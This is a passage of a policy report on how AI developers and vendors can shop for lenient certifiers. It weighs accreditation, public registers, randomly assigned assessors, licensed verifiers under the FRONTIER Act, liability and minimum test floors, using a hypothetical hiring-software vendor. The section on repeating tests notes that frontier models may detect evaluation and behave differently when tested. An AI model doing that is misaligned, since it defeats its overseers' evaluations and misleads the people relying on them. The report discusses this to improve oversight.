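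Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may be the reason. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers that commission audits, 60 get good results and 40 get poor ones. If 15 of the 60 publish but only one of the 40 does, 94 per cent of the published audits are good, compared with 60 per cent of all audits. But the published audits would look much the same if most tools had good ratios, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the audits that employers kept private.

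Employers also have some freedom to choose who does the audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law did not clearly define which tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent. Auditors, vendors and employers had decided both for themselves.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

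This resembles the surprise re-checks in Gujarat in method, though it tested the regulator instead of the auditors. If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught about 6 per cent of them. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, which dealt with enforcement, not the definition of a covered tool. Better enforcement should catch employers that ignore the law, but those that arrange their hiring to fall just outside the definition could still publish nothing.

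### Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001

Concerns about ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, rest more on how the market works than on known cases. A firm can audit a company and issue a certificate without being accredited. The ISO Survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers, so it doesn't show how common unaccredited ones are. A vendor with an unaccredited certificate could satisfy the supermarket that asked Larkfield for "independent AI certification".

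DeepDelver's allegations extend to ISO/IEC 27001, which companies obtain through the same kind of audit. A vendor that sells quick certificates for one standard could easily add the other. Buyers therefore have reason to be careful, but this is not evidence that any vendor has done so.

Narrow scopes are easier to document because certificates state them, but a single narrow scope, such as AWS's, is little evidence of motive. Comparing many certificates with the companies' full product lists would give stronger evidence. If certificates omitted hiring, credit and medical tools much more often than office assistants, and still did so after several renewals, companies would probably be deliberately excluding their riskiest products from audits.

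### Audits without a common standard

Certification shopping is hard to detect when audits have no shared criteria. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed writing about audits that look beyond an AI model to how its parts work together and with their surroundings. They narrowed 4,259 documents to 58, of which at most two (fewer than 5 per cent) cited an established standard.

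About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed or described a way to audit a system instead of applying an existing one. They put forward more than 28 approaches, including scorecards, simulations and browser-style plug-ins. A developer can therefore choose the criteria as well as the assessor, and two favourable audits may have no criteria in common. In the earlier model, *r* (the share of defective systems that the written rules would reject) has no fixed value, because each audit has its own rules.

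The review is weaker evidence of what companies buy. Four-fifths of the documents were journal or conference papers, and academics have more reason to invent a method than to repeat someone else's. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, before AIUC-1 existed, and excluded the ISO and IEEE standards themselves. A search for commercial audits today would probably find many more that cite ISO/IEC 42001, but it may not find many that test a whole system. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI dealt with the model and only 3 per cent with the full system.

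### What nobody outside can yet calculate

Public registers list the companies that hold certificates but not those that applied, so they can't be used to compare schemes' pass rates for signs of leniency. Even complete pass rates would be hard to interpret, because clients in a management-system audit normally get time to correct the faults the auditor finds, so nearly everyone who persists will pass. The number of serious faults per audit would be more informative. Isman used such figures to compare forest certifiers, whose audit reports were public, but companies usually keep their ISO/IEC 42001 audit reports private.

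Sending one system to several assessors would give a direct estimate of *a*, the share of those defective systems that assessors reject. Larkfield's unrepaired interview scorer would be a good candidate. If ten assessors examined it under the same scheme and six passed it, the choice of assessor would matter a great deal. If all ten passed it, the problem would more likely be in the scheme's rules. At £30,000 each, ten audits would cost £300,000, and the assessors would have to be unaware that they were being tested. Neither the study of New York's employers nor the review by Davis and colleagues included such a test.

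The Delve affair could supply something similar by accident. The company says it has more than 1,700 customers and has offered all active ones a second audit. If several hundred accepted and published both reports, researchers could count how many controls passed the first time and failed the second. The comparison would be flawed, because customers with something to hide might decline and others would fix problems before the new audit. Delve is also paying for the second audit and rebuilding the network that supplies the auditors. A customer like Scape, which went to another firm independently, would therefore provide better evidence.

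### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so their assessors have few potential clients, whereas New York's garages tested millions of cars. An assessor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income when one leaves, compared with half a per cent for an assessor with 200. The six companies that signed the White House accord may therefore have more power over their auditors than any car owner had over a garage. But they also attract far more attention from journalists, researchers and rivals, which raises the chance that someone will expose a careless assessment. Six companies are too few for the statistical comparisons that worked for cars and corporate bonds.

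Davis and colleagues describe a small number of providers whose models end up in millions of systems. A much larger market consists of companies that build products on someone else's model. Larkfield and its rivals belong to this larger market, which looks much more like the one for SOC 2 reports, with many small clients in a hurry and customers who rarely read the result. A lenient assessment of one widely used model could also mislead thousands of companies that build on it.

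AI products also change much faster than forests or hip implants. If Larkfield updates its scorer every month and has it tested once a year, 11 of the 12 versions go on sale untested. When one of them fails, the assessor can truthfully say that it examined a different version, so a lenient pass is less likely to damage its reputation. Updates also make shopping harder to recognise. A developer that fails with one assessor can change the product slightly and take the "new version" to another, which outsiders can't distinguish from an honest attempt to fix the fault. Frequent testing, such as AIUC-1's quarterly rounds, leaves fewer versions untested but gives the developer more results to choose from if it can decide which to show.

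Buyers of AI can test the product before relying on it, which buyers of mortgage securities could not do. The supermarket could ask 50 people with a local accent and 50 with a foreign one to read the same answers to Larkfield's scorer. If scores within each group typically vary by 10 points, the gap between the two averages would have a standard error of 2 points, so a 5-point penalty for a foreign accent would probably show up. The test might take a few days and cost less than one bad hiring season. If it found a penalty, the supermarket would have evidence for a complaint against a certifier that had passed the scorer.

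A small employer is unlikely to go to this trouble, and some vendors' contracts may not allow it. Buyers can measure a gap between accents from outside, but they still depend on the auditor to check whether Larkfield closes former employees' accounts on time and where it got its training data. Applicants whom the scorer marks down have to rely on others to detect the problem, because they see one score at most, and usually none.

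## Which safeguards would limit certification shopping, and at what cost?

No single safeguard removes all four of Larkfield's choices: standard, assessor, scope and country of accreditation. Some leave every choice open but make a lenient pass easier to spot or less profitable to sell. Every safeguard requires money or time, or reduces flexibility, and small vendors tend to be affected most.

### Accreditation that checks real audits

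If buyers accepted only accredited assessors, Larkfield would have fewer to choose from. The choice of country would also matter less if accreditation bodies were equally strict. But it is hard to tell from an assessor's written procedures how its staff treat a client, so an accreditation body may also send someone to watch an audit. This can still mislead, because assessors probably do their best work when watched. Forest auditors reported about twice as many violations when an accreditation body inspected their work.

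Software allows a better check because it can be copied. If Larkfield had to keep the exact version that its assessor tested, the accreditation body could repeat the test months later without warning the assessor. In the earlier example of a £30,000 lenient pass, a chance of exposure above 3 per cent was enough to deter the assessor. Once a rival had taken half of the assessor's future clients, the chance had to be above 6 per cent. If the accreditation body repeated one audit in ten and caught four out of five of the lenient passes it rechecked, the chance of exposure would be 8 per cent. At £15,000 per repeat, this would add £1,500 to the cost of the average audit. The calculation assumes that being caught once would end the assessor's business, but an accreditation body would probably start with a warning.

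*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes accrediting people who audit the most capable models. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical analysis in a limited role, so the programme need not exclude researchers who are good at finding dangerous behaviour. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and that would gain business if auditing spread.

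It may be too early to say what an accredited assessor should know. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit them. The UK government likewise decided in September 2025 that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from accreditation.

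The UK government chose to develop the AI assurance profession first. It planned a consortium to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need from clients. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first round in spring 2026. These steps could raise general competence, but a voluntary code gives a lenient assessor little reason to change. Accreditation has gone ahead where a suitable standard exists. UKAS was already running a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 when the government's roadmap appeared, and BSI now holds three accreditations for that standard.

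### Publishing every engagement, scope and refusal

A public register could record each engagement when it begins, with the version under test and the products in and out of scope. It could later record the outcome, including refusals and withdrawals. Larkfield could still apply to three assessors and leave the interview scorer out of scope, but the supermarket would see all three applications and the omission.

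Current proposals don't go this far. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) suggests disclosure in two layers. Assessors would publish their general standards and test methods, but only a compact certificate or score for each client. This would help a buyer tell a demanding assessor from a lenient one without exposing the client's secrets. But if the second layer is a certificate, the public wouldn't learn about refusals, because only clients that pass receive one. A compulsory score would reveal more than a certificate does.

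Langenbucher accepts that disclosure has drawbacks for assessors too. An assessor that spends heavily on a better test would have to reveal it to competitors, and publication could lock in immature methods. Langenbucher thinks disclosure is worth these drawbacks because without it outsiders can't tell when an assessor has failed, so the assessor has no reputation to protect.

Two versions of a proposed American law differ on whether assessors' reports must be published. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would make assessors tell a government office about any important limit on their scope or access, but their report would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaced this with an annual audit whose report the developer must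 publish, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. However, the audit provision does not require a developer to disclose that it dismissed an auditor partway through an audit.

Disclosure can also put candid companies at a disadvantage. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses exposes them to regulators, competitors and potential litigants, while a rival that says little avoids this risk. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against a rule that binds everyone. A register would also need to list only names, dates, scopes and outcomes, which reveal little about how a system works.

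Developers might also seek fewer outside opinions, which is the harder problem. If every failure became public, Larkfield might put off an independent test until it was sure of passing, and so find the accent problem later. The register's rules could exempt private tests on condition that the developer never cites them to customers or regulators. That would protect early testing, but it would also let Larkfield use private tests to find out which assessor is likely to pass it. The rules would therefore have to bar a firm that ran a private test from issuing the certificate. Even then, the firm might tell Larkfield which rival assessor uses easier recordings.

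### Assessors that the developer neither picks nor pays

Groves and colleagues use "third party" only for a reviewer that has no contract with the organisation under review, such as one that a government appoints. By that definition, a certifier that Larkfield hires is a second party, even if its staff are honest.

Random assignment stops a company from choosing its own assessor. Suppose four assessors are qualified to examine interview scorers and one of them is lenient. Larkfield would get the lenient one every time if it could choose, but only 25 per cent of the time if a regulator drew at random. Larkfield might reasonably ask for the right to reject one name before the draw, in case an assessor also advises a competitor. If it used that right to remove a strict assessor, its chance of getting the lenient one would rise only to 33 per cent.

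A levy on vendors' sales can fund the audits. Suppose 500 vendors of hiring software have total sales of £1 billion and each needs a £30,000 audit. The audits would cost £15 million, so the levy would be 1.5 per cent of sales. A vendor with sales of £500,000 would pay £7,500, and one with sales of £20 million would pay £300,000. Small vendors would find this much easier to afford than a flat fee, but large vendors would be subsidising their competitors' audits and would probably object.

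Brundage and colleagues list a levy, a regulator's fund, insurers and business customers as possible sources of payment for audits. They recommend none of these, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. By contrast, the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire auditors of their own choosing by then.

A milder safeguard is to cap the share of income an assessor may earn from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. An assessor that audited only the largest AI developers would struggle to meet either limit. If its only clients were the six signatories and each paid the same fees, each would account for 16.7 per cent of its income. It would need other work, or the limit would have to be higher.

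Assignment has a serious drawback where few people are qualified to do the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. A random draw might send a company's biological-weapons safeguards to a team that specialises in deception. The regulator could draw only from teams with the right expertise, but if there are just two, they and the company will soon know each other well. Assignment looks more practical for hiring software, where many more firms could learn to run the tests. It would still need to be combined with re-checks and adequate pay, as it was in Gujarat.

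### Inspecting the assessors and repeating their tests

Someone other than the client can also check an assessor's work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. A government would approve its standards, and the body could inspect audits, fine assessors and revoke their accreditation. One method would be to give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. The developer would still make all four choices, but assessors would take a greater risk by being lenient.

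PCAOB inspections seem to have made auditors more careful, but the changes to its board and budget in 2026 show how much such a body depends on the government in power. Brundage and colleagues would reduce that dependence by funding the body from several sources, letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and filling many seats with people from outside the AI and auditing industries. This would make the board harder for any one government to capture, but it may also make it slower, and the board could fine an American auditor only if American law allowed it.

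Government institutes could repeat the tests behind a sample of certificates, which would help to estimate *a*, how fully assessors apply the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its American counterpart has much less. Nine governments and the European Commission formed a network in 2024, partly to test models together.

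Larkfield's applicants would gain little from this, because the UK institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI. Even frontier developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and could refuse access to an institute that embarrassed them. A second test can also repeat the first one's mistake. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that frontier models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them and may then behave differently. If a model behaves well for every tester, ten matching results are weak evidence of how it behaves with customers. Repeat testing is a good way to expose a careless assessor, but finding a weakness that all the tests share requires reports of problems after release.

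### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for a market in what they call "private regulators". Under their proposal, a government would decide what outcome it wants and license several private organisations to secure it. Each developer would have to hire one of these organisations, which would compete to find better methods. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took up a similar idea. An early version would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act do not include SB 813 in their examples of state laws that their bill would override.

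The federal proposals call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. The June draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

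| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, measured over three years |
| Regular audit | Twice a year, by the licensed verifier | Yearly, by any competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer; also covers some smaller developers |
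| Check on verifiers' independence | Verifiers disclose their funding and income | Congress's audit office reports on it every year |

The details on verifiers in the July bill come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Both versions let the developer choose its verifier, so how much they limit shopping depends on how the government grants and revokes licences.

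Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes the model, says the bill holds developers and verifiers to one public standard while leaving verifiers free to improve their methods. Fathom has a stake in the bill's success. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by one of its staff, credits the organisation with developing the idea.

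Under the public standard, a verifier must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite answers about the same model, because nobody can measure the benefits or the remaining risk with much confidence. A developer would therefore have good reason to find out beforehand which verifier is more optimistic.

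Under the June draft, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But catastrophes are too rare to expose many lenient verifiers. If a verifier had three clients and its leniency raised each client's yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.5 per cent, the first catastrophe would take about 67 years on average. The government would therefore have to rely on other grounds for revoking a licence, such as outdated methods or a failure to do the promised work, and it would have to inspect what verifiers do to find them. The June draft would help by letting the government order another audit to reproduce a verifier's findings.

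The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own frontier auditing and verification duties on developers, a provision aimed at laws such as the Illinois audit requirement. Developers would avoid duplicate audits under different state rules, but if the federal standard proved weak, no state could set a stricter one.

### Liability and insurance

If people harmed by a certified product could sue the assessor, a lenient pass would cost the assessor more, whichever one the developer chose. The toughest version is strict liability, under which the assessor pays even if it did its work carefully. Some scholars have proposed this for credit rating agencies and other firms that vouch for companies in financial markets.

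Langenbucher argues that strict liability is a poor fit for AI. Accountants know roughly what a "material" error is, but experts still disagree about what "fair" or "explainable" means, so an assessor can't predict what a court will later call a mistake. That makes lawsuits expensive and insurance hard to price. An assessor also sees only part of a system and is rarely the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. To protect itself, it might demand far more than the law requires.

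If an assessor charged £30,000 per certificate and 2 per cent of the tools it certified led to claims of £5 million each, its expected liability would be £100,000 per certificate. It would have to raise its price to at least £130,000 to cover the claims and still earn its fee, or stop certifying. Brundage and colleagues worry that assessors would turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check.

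Ordinary negligence rules are milder but unpredictable. After the PIP breast-implant scandal, Germany's highest civil court held that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent for the same work under the same European law. The AI Act hasn't resolved this. It requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but according to Langenbucher it doesn't make clear whether the insurance must cover injured people or only the client.

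A narrower rule could avoid much of this trouble by making assessors liable for false statements about their own work. If an assessor reports testing 200 speakers but tested only 20, a court can find fault without deciding what counts as fair. The June draft, by contrast, would have protected licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone could show that wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. A merely careless verifier could have lost its licence but would have owed the victims nothing. Brundage and colleagues also favour some legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow good practice, and they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable.

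Insurers pay for failures, so they want accurate assessments. They could apply pressure without a lawsuit by choosing the assessor themselves. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from general policies, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover. They expect insurance to work better for everyday operating risks than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

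An insurer also has no financial interest in preventing harm it doesn't have to pay for. Suppose Larkfield's scorer wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants, and five of them find out and win £20,000 each. The insurer loses £100,000, which may be less than the cost of careful testing for all its clients. It would have a much stronger reason to test an agent that can send money to the wrong supplier.

### The case for keeping several schemes

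One compulsory scheme with one assessor would end certification shopping. Few advocates of better AI assurance propose this, and protecting their own businesses is only part of the reason.

Nobody yet knows which tests work best. If there were only one scheme and it used poor tests, the mistake would affect every product, and there would be no rival results to reveal it. The UK government warned that certifying assurance methods now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards already restrict what an assessor may look at. New schemes can also add useful tests, such as AIUC-1's quarterly tests of agents, which a committee that revised one official standard every few years might not have tried so soon.

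Capacity is another reason. Brundage and colleagues say there would not be enough assessors if all frontier developers asked for the most thorough audits at once. New assessors and schemes can add people and methods. When the number of medical device assessors fell in Europe, queues formed quickly. Brundage and colleagues also want a broad pool of assessors so that one organisation's failure does not bring down the whole system.

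Small vendors may also need a cheaper route to certification. The UK government cites a survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms gave up because of the cost. A ten-person company that updates its product monthly could release several new versions before its certificate arrived.

Having several schemes also protects buyers against one that is mistaken or captured by the industry, but only if buyers see all the results. Suppose three schemes each miss a certain fault 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another. With only one scheme, a product with that fault passes 30 per cent of the time. If there are three schemes and refusals are hidden, a developer that tries each in turn gets at least one pass 66 per cent of the time. If the developer must go through all three and publish the results, all three miss the fault only 3 per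 cent of the time. Three audits cost three times as much, so this protection makes more sense for a frontier model than for Larkfield.

### A minimum floor with public scopes

A floor is a set of requirements that every recognised scheme must meet. It limits the choice of standard while letting schemes differ above the minimum. Food retailers' benchmarking works in much the same way. The FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for verifiers' assessments.

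Suppose a regulator sets three rules for hiring software. Every recognised scheme must test interview scorers with the same answers spoken in different accents, and fail any scorer with an average gap between accents of more than 3 points out of 100. Every certificate must list all the vendor's hiring tools and mark the ones the assessor left out. Every assessor must enter each engagement in a public register before starting work, and add the result later. Larkfield's scorer takes 5 points off applicants with foreign accents.

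Testing more speakers makes a faulty scorer less likely to pass by luck. With 50 speakers in each group, as in the supermarket's test, the standard error is 2 points, and the faulty scorer would pass an honest test 16 per cent of the time. Over three attempts with different speakers, its chance of passing at least once would be 40 per cent. With 200 speakers in each group, the standard error falls to 1 point, and those chances fall to 2 per cent and 7 per cent. The floor should therefore set the sample size as well as the limit. If each speaker costs £20, the larger test costs £8,000 instead of £2,000, a difference that will matter to small vendors.

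| What Larkfield might try | Effect of the floor and the register |
|---|---|
| Pick a scheme with no accent test | Stops it, because no recognised scheme can omit the test |
| Leave the interview scorer out of scope | Allows it, but the certificate names the scorer as untested |
| Apply to assessors until one passes the scorer | Allows it, but buyers can see the earlier failures |
| Hire an assessor supervised by a lax accreditation body abroad | Allows it, though the assessor must run the same test |
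| Hire an assessor that recruits speakers with mild accents | Doesn't stop it |
| Sell the scorer through a sister company | Doesn't stop it unless the rules cover corporate groups |
| Fix the accent gap and ignore a penalty for speech impairments | Doesn't stop it, because the floor has no test for that |

Speakers with mild accents are the most worrying case. If the scorer takes only 2 points off their answers, it will pass the larger test 84 per cent of the time, and the assessor can truthfully report that it tested 200 foreign speakers. The floor raises *r*, the strictness of the written rules, but the assessor still determines *a*. A public body could supply the recordings and change them regularly, which would also make it harder for Larkfield to train its scorer on the test, but that body would need its own money and staff.

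The 3-point limit could also discourage improvement. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a regulatory minimum can become a ceiling, and a vendor with a gap of 2.9 points would have little reason to narrow it if every buyer accepted any recognised certificate. A vaguer rule, such as "no unreasonable disadvantage", would make it harder for vendors to aim for the bare minimum, but it would let each assessor decide what is reasonable, and Larkfield could again look for a lenient one. Publishing the measured gap next to the pass would keep the firm limit and still let the supermarket prefer a scorer with a gap of half a point.
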